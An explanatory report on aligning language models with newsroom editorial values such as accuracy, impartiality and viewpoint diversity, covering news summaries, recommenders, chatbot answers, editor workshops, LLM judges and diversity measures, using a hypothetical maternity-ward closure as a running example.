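# Aligning Language Models with Editorial Values in News Personalization and Summarization

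## What are editorial values, and where do language models now handle the news?

Editorial values are the norms by which a newsroom selects and presents news, such as accuracy, impartiality, diversity and public service. Editors long applied them by hand to each story and front page. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do part of that work. They condense articles into bullet points, help to sort stories for individual readers, and answer questions about current events. The journalist Katya Gorchinskaya has built a database of AI adoption in news organisations with examples from 142 countries, according to *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* (2026), published by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Language models also handle a good deal of news outside newsrooms,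 in search engines and chatbots that no editor controls.

### Four values in one story

Suppose a regional health authority proposes to close the maternity ward of a small-town hospital and opens a three-month public consultation. The local newspaper breaks the story.

Accuracy means stating what the facts support, as strongly as they support it. The authority has proposed the closure but not decided on it, so "the ward will close in June" is inaccurate, even though the ward, the month and the plan are all real.

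Impartiality means not taking a side in a dispute. The authority argues that the ward cannot recruit enough midwives to be safe. Campaigners reply that a 50-minute drive to the next hospital is the greater danger. An impartial report sets out both arguments and lets the reader decide. But if the authority's recruitment figures are wrong, the reporter should say so, because impartiality does not require treating checkable claims as matters of opinion.

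Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions and voices on an issue, not the range of topics. A report that quotes the authority's chief executive and the campaign's organiser at equal length is even-handed between them, but it may still leave out the midwives, the obstetricians who favour larger units, and the women who have no car.

Public service is the duty to serve the whole public, including people of little commercial interest. Public service media, such as the BBC, have this duty by law or charter. The ward matters a great deal to a few thousand households but little to anyone else, so the story will never draw much traffic. A public service broadcaster should cover it anyway and try to reach those households with it while the consultation is still open.

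Newsrooms weigh these values differently. A campaigning newspaper may openly oppose the closure and still be strict about accuracy. Many people still want impartial news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. In that survey, 45% preferred news that does not take sides, more than twice the share who wanted news that shares their point of view. Opinion on public service news is more divided. In the 26 surveyed countries with significant public service providers, 37% thought it had a positive effect on life in their country and 22% a negative one, with very large gaps between left and right in the US, Germany, Spain and the UK.

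### The publisher's own summary

The newspaper's article on the ward is 900 words long, and a language model drafts three bullet points for the top of the page. The publisher chooses the model, usually licensing one from an AI company. Someone in the newsroom writes the instruction that goes with every article, which might ask for three points of under 20 words each that use only facts in the text. The publisher is also responsible for errors. If a bullet point presents the closure as settled, readers complain to the newspaper, which prints the correction.

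To produce the summary, software first splits the instruction and the article into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until the model produces a marker that ends the summary. If x stands for the instruction and the article together, the probability of a summary made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ is

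P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No term in this product compares a finished sentence with the article. Training makes well-supported sentences likely, which is why most summaries stay close to their source. But "will close" can still be more likely than "may close", for instance because so many headlines about threatened wards use the firmer wording. Researchers call a summary faithful if the source text supports every claim in it. A hallucination is a statement by a model that the source or the facts do not support.

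Faithfulness is only part of what an editor wants. Three bullet points that all restate the authority's case could be faithful to the article word for word and still fail on impartiality. A 60-word summary is likely to drop the midwives and the women without cars first.

### The publisher's personalized front page

The newspaper's app orders its stories differently for each reader. The software that does this, called a news recommender, works in stages. It first collects candidates, perhaps a few hundred recent articles that the reader has not yet opened.

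It then gives each candidate a score. One common method represents an article as a list of numbers, known as an embedding, which a language model can compute from the text in such a way that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. Averaging the lists of the articles that a reader has opened gives a profile of that reader. If the profile is u and a new article's list is a, the score can be the dot product

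u · a = u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + uₖaₖ

which is large when the article resembles the reader's past choices. More elaborate systems estimate the probability of a click, or the expected reading time. Finally the software ranks the candidates by score and applies any rules that the editors have set, such as keeping the day's lead story in the top position for everyone.

A subscriber who lives near the hospital but mostly reads about football may never see the ward story, because it scores below forty match reports and transfer rumours.

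The publisher chooses the model in this setting too, by building a recommender or buying one, but the instructions are rarely written as sentences. Product managers and data scientists decide which quantity the score should predict, and editors add rules around it. If that quantity is an engagement metric (a measure of reader behaviour, such as clicks, reading time or subscriptions), the score does not account for a story's public importance. It is also less clear who is responsible. In principle the publisher answers for its front page, but there are now thousands of front pages, none of them contains a false sentence, and a reader who missed the consultation cannot know there is anything to complain about. It is disputed whether omissions like this add up to filter bubbles, in which personalization narrows what people see.

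### An outside assistant's answer

Another resident asks an AI assistant, a general chatbot, whether the maternity ward is closing instead of reading the newspaper. The model's training may have ended months before the authority made its proposal. Developers address this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software turns the question into search queries, runs them against an index of web pages and selects the best-matching passages. The software adds these passages to the model's input, along with the question and the developer's instructions. The model then generates an answer token by token, as it would a summary, and the system usually attaches links.

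Each of these steps can fail. The search may return last year's article about an earlier closure plan, or the authority's press release, because the newspaper's report is behind a paywall. The model may conflate two documents or fill a gap with something from its training data. A link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it. A joint test by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service broadcasters, found significant issues in 45% of assistants' answers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

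The AI company chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides how the search picks its sources. The newspaper has no say unless it blocks the company's crawler or signs a contract with the company. It is also unclear who is responsible for mistakes. The newspaper cannot correct text it did not publish, and the resident who got the wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong. Luis Jiménez of the EBU's news service complained, in remarks carried by Advanced Television, that AI companies are "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences" and making bylines and editorial principles invisible. The EBU has an interest here, since its members want readers back. Still, readers see the byline only if they follow the link, and in the Reuters Institute survey 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often do. The figure for search engines was 44%. Both figures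 are self-reported and may be too high.

Search engines extend the same arrangement to people who never open a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with the search results. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google switches them off for certain news queries, particularly on breaking or developing stories, but shows them for more contextual searches. A search for the latest on the ward would probably return news articles without an AI Overview, while a search for why maternity wards are closing might well include one.

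### What it means to align a model with editorial values

In AI research, aligning a model means getting it to behave as a person or group intends. In this report, the group is a newsroom and the intentions are its editorial values.

By the time a newsroom uses a general-purpose model, its developer has already shaped how it responds. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent and gives it many of the habits of the people who wrote that text. In further training, staff write guidelines and sample answers, human raters or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely. In the guidelines, the developer has to decide when the model should refuse, what tone it should take on a political dispute and how readily it should express doubt. It makes these decisions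 for a product that also has to serve programmers, students and people planning a holiday.

Much of the result suits a newsroom well enough, since no developer wants false statements, but some of it does not. A model trained strongly to be helpful may end its summary of the ward story with advice for expectant mothers that is not in the article. Training against offensive language may lead it to soften an insult shouted at the consultation meeting, even though the insult is the news. And what raters in one country consider balanced may not meet a broadcaster's impartiality rules in another.

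In its own products, a publisher can try to counter these defaults by writing detailed instructions, training the model further on its own journalism, restricting it to the article at hand, or having an editor check each text before publication. Instructions change how likely different outputs are, but they do not undo the earlier training or guarantee any particular output. To align a recommender, the publisher can choose a different quantity to score or reorder the list afterwards. It cannot change the model behind an outside assistant, so there it has to rely on negotiation and the law.

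### How many people get news this way, and what they think of it

Few people so far use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people across 48 markets do so in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use did not grow in the US, the UK, France or Germany, and the UK had the lowest share of any market, at 4%. Only 1% of respondents worldwide call AI their main source of news. The early users are mostly people who already follow the news closely. Of these users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries, according to the Reuters Institute. A third ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, so publishers' standing now depends in part on the output of models they did not choose.

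Far more people come across AI-written text without looking for it than deliberately use AI to get news. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026), in *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries (Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US) in August and September 2026. In the previous week, 57% had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine, and 49% had come across an AI feature on a news site or app. Simon's account of the results, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), adds that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. In the six countries with earlier data, deliberate use for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026, while use for getting information of any kind rose from 11% to 38% over the same period. The two are hard to separate, since someone who asks a chatbot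 why maternity wards are closing may not think of it as getting news.

Trust in news in general fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust in news from chatbots is lower, at 20%, but the Reuters Institute reports that it is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Simon reports that 72% of those in the nine-country survey who had used AI for news trusted the answers. Some of this trust must be due to selection, because people who distrust a tool tend not to use it. High trust among users also doesn't show that the answers are right. When asked why they use AI, 64% of users chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

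Attitudes to journalism produced by AI are much less favorable. Simon and colleagues found that 67% of people are comfortable with news made by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The latter figure has not changed since 2024 (Coats, 2026, *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*), although weekly use of AI has grown enormously. Discomfort is especially high for commentary and opinion (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Nielsen, a co-author of the survey, reports in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI* that more people are pessimistic than optimistic about how the news media's use of AI will affect society, though they are far more pessimistic about politicians' use of it.

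High trust among users is compatible with low comfort among the public. If 9% of people use AI for news and 72% of those trust the answers, the trusting users make up only about 6% of the public. The trust question also concerns answers that people asked for, whereas the comfort question concerns articles that a news organisation publishes under its name. Publishers, who still promise to keep a "human in the loop", may be more troubled that the share of people comfortable with AI-made news rose only from 12% to 19% when the survey question added some human oversight.

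## How does a newsroom turn its values into instructions a model can follow?

Many news organisations have published rules on AI, most of which tell staff when they may use a model and what they then owe the audience. Under the BBC's updated guidance, as quoted by the trade publication IBC, any use of AI in creating, presenting or distributing content "must be transparent and clear to the audience". PBS's *Applying Standards to Generative AI Tools* extends the US public broadcaster's existing standards to AI, so producers may not hand their editorial role to a machine any more than to another outside party. A broadcaster's representative told the EBU (2025) that its internal guidance advised against using generative AI to create news directly but accepted its use for summaries and reformatting.

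In November 2023, a working group convened by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders produced the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, an international text with ten points. The industry did not fully agree even on points this general. WAN-IFRA (2023), the world association of news publishers, took part in the discussions but declined to endorse the final version, citing publishers' concerns.

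Rules like these help little with the three bullet points on the maternity ward. Under the BBC's rule the newspaper would print a label above them, and under the PBS rule an editor would make the final decision. But the model still has to write either "will close" or "may close", and either give the midwives a bullet point or leave them out. A trained sub-editor can work out from experience what "be impartial" means in a case like this, whereas a model's response to the same instruction depends on how its developer trained it.

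*Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) finds no consensus on which values journalists should follow, so newsrooms have no common list to copy. The paper quotes an earlier description of lists of journalistic values as "an important starting point, nothing less and nothing more".

The same value can also mean different things in different tasks. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) observed a day-long workshop with 23 people who work in or around US journalism. Participants who discussed summarization cared about length and engagement when the summaries were for readers, and more about bias and source attribution when they were for reporters. Some accepted lower accuracy in internal tools than in published text. One participant said that journalism is "not a uniform industry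 for bias, or accuracy". According to *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dutch newsrooms treat their AI guidelines as "living documents" and revise them as they learn more.

### What editors know but have not written down

An editor may change "claim" to "say" in "Campaigners claim the drive is dangerous" almost without thinking. The same editor might explain impartiality as hearing both sides and never mention reporting verbs. Scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people use reliably but cannot fully put into words.

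In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) draw on Donald Schön's account of professional expertise, in which practitioners show much of what they know only by doing the work. They argue that editors who are asked to describe their standards in the abstract mostly give official policy or personal rationalizations. Li and colleagues observed a similar difficulty among journalists, many of whom judged models with instinctive, "vibe-based" tests that they struggled to turn into metrics.

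A newsroom's tacit knowledge is not always worth preserving. For example, editors may habitually quote officials first, and if they have never noticed the habit, they can't defend it or drop it. Writing a standard down at least lets colleagues debate it.

### Two workshops at an encyclopedia

Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that is developing a chatbot to answer questions from its own articles. Editors cannot review these answers before publication, because the model writes each one on demand. The project had already set three limits: the chatbot should use only the encyclopedia's content, decline questions outside its scope, and favor the most relevant material over complete coverage.

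The first workshop, in late 2025, brought together four senior editors, a project manager and a researcher. All four editors help train new colleagues, so they know the house style well. They worried most about the sources, because some articles are out of date or contradict each other and the chatbot might present them as current. They also found the chatbot's tone too academic for the young and non-specialist readers who now make up most of the audience. The group agreed to filter articles by quality and recency and to change the tone, but nobody could specify the new tone precisely enough for developers to implement it.

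The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore started with editing. Four editors, three of them returning, each received 20 real questions and answers from a public prototype. Before the workshop, each editor chose three answers and edited them as they would any other text. At the workshop they presented their changes, and the group turned the reasons for those changes into a list of values, practices and boundaries. The group first collected as many entries as it could, including contradictory ones, then resolved the contradictions or decided which entry should take priority.

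Next, the editors worked on new answers together, and they had to base every change on an entry in the list. If they thought a change was necessary but no entry supported it, they had to amend the list to cover it. Finally, they ranked the entries by their value and by the effort needed to implement them.

The real answers mainly led the editors to discuss content and structure. One answer, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false but left out context, and an editor feared that it would reinforce prejudice. When a user asked about train departures, the chatbot described the stations' geography and history before saying that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. The editors wanted the answer to start with that conclusion.

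Style had come up in both workshops, but the editors managed to put rules on tone into words only when they saw text that was wrong on purpose. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write four answers in exaggerated styles, including a popular-science storyteller, a chatty companion for middle-school pupils and a social media personality with emojis. The editors had no complaint about the information in these answers, but one said that "the tone is off somehow". They objected to addressing the reader as "you", guessing what the reader knows and storytelling.

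The resulting editorial standard has five values: respect for the reader's time, appropriate context, good teaching, no condescension, and a neutral, measured tone. Twelve rules make these values more concrete. Some concern structure, such as opening with a paragraph that summarizes the answer, showing how the system interpreted the question, and saving detail for later. Others concern language and context: defining essential concepts, avoiding jargon, giving the time and place of historical facts, and taking examples only from the source material. The rest mostly list things to avoid, including emotional judgments, figurative language, direct address, and assumptions about the reader.

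Developers then replaced the conversational format with an impersonal one that opens with a summary paragraph. Enni and colleagues do not measure how often the new answers follow the twelve rules, so the study is stronger evidence for the method of writing a standard than for the claim that a model will follow one.

The encyclopedia's managers and editors also wanted different things. Management put at least as much weight on accessibility and was more willing to depart from the formal style. Because management owns the project, it can override the standard without asking the editors. Enni and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend making editors formal co-owners who regularly review the system's output and must approve any change to the standard. Newsrooms have a similar problem. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 sources on AI and journalism, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026)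 find that vendors and managers usually drive the adoption of AI and that journalists have little part in designing the systems.

### What carries over to news

Enni and colleagues expect their approach to work for broadcasters and news publishers, but they tested it only at the encyclopedia, with five editors. The procedure should transfer easily, because a newspaper has plenty of model-written summaries for its editors to mark up and could make deliberately bad ones in an afternoon. Several of the rules would also suit a news summary, especially those that require the opening paragraph to give the main point and ban examples from outside the source.

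The rules would still leave out much of what makes news difficult. The ward story consists largely of claims by people who disagree with each other, unlike an encyclopedia article, which usually presents settled knowledge. None of the twelve rules covers attribution, allegations, replies from people under criticism or facts that may change by the evening. A ban on narrative language would also rule out good summaries of features. Participants in the workshop that Li and colleagues observed distinguished factual stories, which need accurate representation, from narrative ones, which also need tension. A newspaper would probably need several standards, or one standard with exceptions for different kinds of story.

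### Four ways to apply a standard

A newsroom can add instructions or examples to a model's input, fine-tune the model, or leave both unchanged and check the output.

A prompt is the easiest to change, because an editor can revise it in a minute without a programmer. It can contain any rule that editors can put into words, including conditions such as "if the article reports a dispute, name the source of each disputed claim". But a prompt gives much less certainty than a formula. Bastian and colleagues point out that the designer of a news recommender can specify exactly how it ranks stories, whereas someone adjusting the instructions for a summary still faces a black box. Two rules in the same prompt may conflict, and small changes in wording can have unintended effects.

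Examples can convey what editors find hard to describe. The newsroom adds a few articles to the prompt, each with an approved summary, and the model continues the pattern. The answers that the encyclopedia's editors marked up would make good examples, since the edited versions have the right tone even where no rule describes it. But the model may also copy accidental features of the examples. If they all concern disputes between two parties, it may present two opposing sides for a story that has only one side or more than two.

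Fine-tuning means training the model further, which alters its internal parameters θ and with them the probability P_θ(y | x) of a summary y for an article x. With N articles x₁ to x_N and approved summaries y₁ to y_N, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = − [log P_θ(y₁ | x₁) + … + log P_θ(y_N | x_N)]

and so makes texts like the approved ones more likely. Alternatively, editors can compare pairs of drafts, as the developer's raters do, and the newsroom can train the model on their preferences. Fine-tuning suits a pervasive house style that would take pages to describe. It suits individual rules less well, because editors cannot look inside the model to see which rule it has learned, and changing a rule takes new data and another round of training. A model trained on the newspaper's archive will also pick up the archive's faults. Enni and colleagues have a further objection to collecting preferences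 in this way: editors supply data, and developers decide what the data mean.

Output checks run after the model has written its draft. Ordinary code can count words or search for a forbidden phrase without error, and a second model can judge whether a disputed claim has a source. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) recommends using models for the steps that need judgment and code for everything else. If a check detects a fault, it can stop the summary from appearing, which no prompt can guarantee. It cannot write a better summary, so someone has to edit the draft or run the model again.

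Some systems enforce rules as the model writes. In constrained generation, the software sets the probability of certain next tokens to zero, so the model can only produce text in a fixed format, such as three bullet points. The encyclopedia combined this with changes to the model's input. It started with the rules on structure, partly because the editors gave them high priority and partly because these techniques can enforce them much more easily than a rule such as "do not talk down to the reader."

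### The Public Service Algorithm

The EBU has applied the same idea to choosing stories. European public service broadcasters share their journalism through a project called A European Perspective, which receives about 2,000 new articles a day, far more than its editors can read. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) tested whether language models could rate these articles by editorial values, so that editors could set a minimum score for what readers see. At Swedish Radio, by contrast, editors score the stories themselves.

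A committee of mostly senior editors had developed four criteria since 2022. In-depth analysis means expert analysis based on facts. Diversity means new voices from under-reported communities. Cross-border relevance means a story matters to a wider European audience, even if it concerns a local event. Forward-looking stories present constructive approaches to common problems.

Each criterion has a short guide for editors and a longer one for models. The editors' guide to diversity begins "Stories on under-reported communities or groups" and adds one sentence that ranks stories higher if they promote the views and testimonies of people from across European society, including marginalised groups. The models' guide begins with the same words, then adds the condition "does include national or ethnic minorities and/or linguistic minorities" in brackets. It defines a testimony as a direct or indirect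 quotation from someone other than the author. It also requires the article to mention how or why a group is disadvantaged, gives the Roma, Sami and Basques as examples of indigenous minorities, and counts German speakers in Belgium as a linguistic minority.

Editors and models then used the same scoring guidance, with one point for each of five features:

- a focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority
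- a focus on disability or a disadvantaged age group
- a focus on a gender or sexual minority
- a personal view or testimony
- an explanation of the group's vulnerability or of how the issue affects it

Mel and Noir wanted the prompts to extend the criteria without reinterpreting them, but the added details change their meaning. A thorough report on Sami reindeer herders, with interviews and an account of their difficulties, would earn three points out of five. To earn all five, a story would have to focus on three kinds of group at once, which is a poor measure of its quality. A report on women without cars who depend on the maternity ward might get two, because the list of groups does not include rural isolation or poverty. The prompt for in-depth analysis also does not let a journalist count as the expert voice if the byline names only a news agency, a condition that is not in the editors'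 guide.

For the test, Mel and Noir drew 30 articles at random and had them translated into English. They recruited 30 editors, but only 27 took part, and many rated only some of the articles. The paper reports more than 4,000 individual ratings, but 30 editors, 30 articles and four criteria allow at most 3,600. On diversity, 293 zeros made up 55.1% of the scores, which implies about 530 ratings for that criterion.

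Eight models rated the same articles: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral NeMo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2. Each criterion had its own prompt, and the models wrote a rationale before giving a score. Editors can read the rationale to see which condition led to a rating, which they can't do with a click prediction.

### How far the editors agreed

Before comparing models with editors, one has to know whether the editors agreed with each other. Mel and Noir used an intraclass correlation called ICC(2,k), which measures the reliability of the average score of k raters. The standard formula is

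ICC(2,k) = (MS_B − MS_E) / (MS_B + (MS_R − MS_E)/n)

where n is the number of articles. MS_B measures how much the articles' average scores differ, MS_R how much the editors differ in strictness, and MS_E the variation that remains. The result is close to 1 if the articles differ far more than the editors do. The formula printed in the paper has an extra term in the denominator, (k − 1)/n × MS_E. Mel and Noir calculated their figures with a standard statistics package, so the misprint probably did not affect the results.

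The panel's reliability was excellent for in-depth analysis (0.942), good for cross-border relevance (0.891) and diversity (0.791), and moderate for forward-looking stories (0.747). These labels follow the usual cutoffs of 0.9 for excellent, 0.75 for good and 0.5 for moderate.

These figures describe the average of a whole panel, and averaging many noisy scores gives a fairly stable result. If R is the panel's reliability, the reliability of a single editor is

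ICC(2,1) = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Mel and Noir left out editors who had rated too few articles and do not state how many remained for each criterion. If 20 remained, for example, the result for forward-looking stories would be 0.747 / (20 − 19 × 0.747), or about 0.13.

| Criterion | Reliability of the panel's average | Implied reliability of one editor, if the panel had 20 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.45 |
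| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.16 |
| Forward-looking | 0.747 | 0.13 |

With a panel of ten, the figure for forward-looking stories would still be poor, at 0.23. The editors also differed in their average scores. For diversity, one editor's mean was 0.18 and another's was 3.2. If a single editor applied such a criterion on each shift, a newsroom's selections would vary greatly from day to day, even without a model.

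### How well the models matched the panel

Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores, ranked the articles and compared the editors' top five with each model's. The paper's list of selections shows that the best models, Qwen and Mistral NeMo, each chose four of the editors' five. GPT-4o and the two Llama models chose three, and the other three models chose two. Mel and Noir report a "75% overlap" for Qwen and Mistral NeMo, which is impossible with five articles; the correct figure is 80%.

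Four matches out of five is far better than chance. Someone who picked five of the 30 articles at random would get 0.83 matches on average, and four or more less than once in 1,000 attempts. Two matches are much less impressive, because a random pick gets two or more 18% of the time.

A second measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of the order and of near misses. If relᵢ is the editors' average score for the article that a model ranks in place i, then

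DCG@5 = rel₁/log₂ 2 + rel₂/log₂ 3 + … + rel₅/log₂ 6

and dividing by the highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1. Qwen reached 0.95 and Mistral Large 0.51. Command R+ scored 0.82 with only two matches, which suggests that its other choices were articles that the editors also rated fairly well.

The overlap shows less about the individual values because the ranking combines all four criteria. Most articles scored low on diversity and forward-looking content, so in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance probably decided much of the top five. The models also tended to give lower diversity scores than the editors. A fairer test would compare one editor's top five with that of the remaining editors and see whether a model's comes closer. Even that would be a small experiment, with only 30 articles, all translated.

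### Newer models as editorial judges

The eight models are now old, and later studies have tested better ones. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, wrote four news values into a prompt: timeliness, impact, controversy and general audience appeal. Five OpenAI models then searched 20 trade press articles for examples of AI use in newsrooms and rated each example's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The model o3 found 72 of the 75 examples the researchers had identified, with seven false alarms. The newer GPT-5 did worse with the same prompt, finding 60 examples with 24 false alarms.

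All five models were weaker at judging newsworthiness. Depending on the model, 14% to 46% of ratings matched the human average exactly, and 72% to 92% came within one point. The three human raters also agreed little with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.03 and 0.29 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). In a one-week trial with o3, a reporter on the beat found a consistent pattern in the disagreements. The model gave high ratings to vague but technically novel ideas and undervalued concrete changes in real newsrooms.

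More careful definitions seem to help both people and models. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior figures from journalism, intelligence, policy and other fields about specific AI answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and had other experts label answers by these standards. They then revised an automated judge until it matched those labels as closely as possible. The researchers work mainly at Forum AI, which builds such judges and so has an interest in the result.

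Their standard for neutrality is a flowchart that sorts the user's question by type and then applies the rules for that type. If a user asks for the best case for closing a maternity ward, the model may argue one side but must not refuse. If the user asks whether the ward should close, the model must set out the competing views without steering the user toward one. If the question contains a false premise, the model must correct it without overdoing the correction.

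On about 160 test items, two experts reached an agreement of 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. The automated judge then reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the final expert verdicts. F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's verdicts of a given kind are right) and recall (how many of the cases of that kind it finds), and 1 is a perfect score. The experts agreed less about whether a failed answer leaned left or right, with an alpha of 0.65, just below the researchers' own threshold of 0.67.

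Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge of source quality with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own rubrics. In detecting bad sources, their judge reached a kappa of 0.79, against 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The comparison was uneven because their judge was calibrated on about 230 expert-labelled sources, while the agents saw no labels, had only one round of revision, and could not have known that the experts would count all commercial content as bad. The experiment shows that a model cannot guess an unstated editorial standard, but it does not show how much the interviews added beyond the labels.

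*NewsBench*, a companion paper from the same group (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), reports that agreement between experts on types of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined the guidelines. The judge in that test ran on GPT-5.2. Clear definitions do not make a standard neutral, however, and a newsroom that adopts a ready-made judge also adopts its developers' editorial decisions. Wilde and colleagues class Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with RT and Xinhua, and the BBC as independent. Their experts marked ambiguous factual claims as true and reserved "false" for clear contradictions, whereas many newspapers would hold an ambiguous claim back until someone had confirmed it.

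Judging one quality at a time also helps. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with human judgments of news articles 53% of the time when it gave a single overall verdict, and 72% of the time when it considered six qualities separately, including objectivity and factual consistency.

### A short rubric for impartiality

Suppose the newspaper wants to check whether its bullet points are impartial. It could score them on a five-level scale like the one *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses for factual consistency, where a 5 means that the article supports every claim and a 3 means that there is one clear distortion. But an editor can't tell from a single score which sentence to change. Goldfarb and colleagues instead give each rule a name, examples that pass and fail, and in many cases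 a substitution test. The newspaper's editors mark up 20 old summaries, then settle on four rules in this format.

They try the rules on the ward story, which now includes a disputed figure. The authority says the ward is unsafe because 11 of its 20 midwife posts are vacant, but the reporter checked its staffing records and found seven vacancies. The campaigners' argument about the 50-minute drive has not changed.

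The model produces this summary:

- The health authority has proposed closing the maternity ward and opened a three-month consultation.
- The ward is unsafe because 11 of its 20 midwife posts are vacant.
- Campaigners claim that a 50-minute drive to the next hospital would put mothers at risk.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases | Does the summary give the main argument of each side in the article? | Pass |
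| Attribution | Does every disputed claim have a named source? | Fail: "The ward is unsafe" appears as fact |
| Even wording | If the two sides swapped places, would the editor accept the same reporting verbs and adjectives? | Fail: only the campaigners "claim" |
| Checked facts | If the article shows that a claim is wrong, does the summary reflect this? | Fail: the records show seven vacancies, not 11 |

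The newspaper sends a summary back if it fails any rule, since an average would let three good sentences make up for one that takes sides. The corrected version leaves the first bullet point alone and changes the other two:

- The authority says staffing makes the ward unsafe, but its records show seven vacancies, not the 11 it cited.
- Campaigners say the 50-minute drive to the next hospital is the greater danger.

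This version follows all four rules, but it still leaves out the midwives and the women without cars. Viewpoint diversity needs its own rubric and probably a fourth bullet point.

Code could flag the word "claim", but a person or a second model must compare the summary with the article to check the other three rules. Editors may also disagree about the result. One might object that the new summary corrects the authority but leaves the campaigners' argument unchallenged, and another might reply that the reporter checked both and found only one mistake. Whichever view prevails, the editors should add the case to the fourth rule as an example, because the same problem will come up in the next dispute.

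## What counts as a diverse selection of news, and how is it measured?

The rubric for the ward story tests one summary at a time, but diversity is a property of a whole selection. An editor therefore has to look at all the stories on a front page together and decide in what ways they should differ. Engineers usually measure diversity as the average difference between pairs of items in a list. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search for "orange", where a good answer by this standard covers the color, the fruit, the telecom company and the Dutch royal family. A front page with a match report, a recipe, a horoscope and a weather forecast would also score well, even though it leaves out the possible closure of the maternity ward.

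### Four views of democracy, four front pages

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that a recommender can contribute to democracy in several ways, and that its designers must first decide which values it should promote. Theories of democracy differ on what citizens need to know, and therefore on what counts as a diverse selection. Helberger discusses liberal, participatory and deliberative theories at length and critical theory only briefly. Vrijenhoek and colleagues, including Helberger, drew up design criteria for all four.

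In the liberal view, citizens know best what they need. They should hear about crises and be able to cast an informed vote, but otherwise they may read what they like, including cat videos and celebrity news. A recommender should therefore match each reader's interests and preferred style. Helberger adds that the essential news need not be among the recommendations if the rest of the site carries it. The liberal argument holds only if the software correctly identifies what readers want.

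In the participatory view, citizens have an active role in their community and need to follow politics. Readers may see different articles, at different levels of difficulty, but the articles should cover the same important topics and reflect the main viewpoints in society in proportion to their strength.

Supporters of the deliberative view expect citizens to form opinions by weighing arguments, including ones they had not considered. Under this view, a recommender should focus on the issues at the center of public debate, give competing views equal space and favor articles with a calm, impartial tone.

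Critical theorists object that calm, rational debate favors people who already have power. They would give priority to marginalized voices and make room for anger and personal stories.

Suppose the subscriber who mostly reads about football opens the local newspaper's app. The four views might lead to these front pages:

| Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striker faces six weeks out | Your maternity ward may close: how to have your say | Should the ward close? Both sides answer the same five questions | No car, no bus, no ward: three expectant mothers speak out |
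| Five young goalkeepers to watch | Council budget: what the main parties would cut | Midwives and obstetricians on how large a safe unit must be | Night-shift midwives: "Managers have ignored us for years" |
| Ward consultation ends on Friday | Why bus fares are going up, in two minutes | The case for and against cheaper buses | Travellers' site loses its only bus stop |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the four views better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. A public service broadcaster probably has less freedom to choose, because its duty to serve the whole public is hard to reconcile with a page based only on the liberal view.

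### Five measures

To turn these views into numbers, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures, each of which compares a reader's recommendations with something else:

- Calibration compares the topics of the recommended articles, or their reading difficulty, with those of the articles the reader has opened before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events in one reader's recommendations with the events in other readers' recommendations.
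- Activation compares the emotional intensity of the recommended articles with that of all the articles available.
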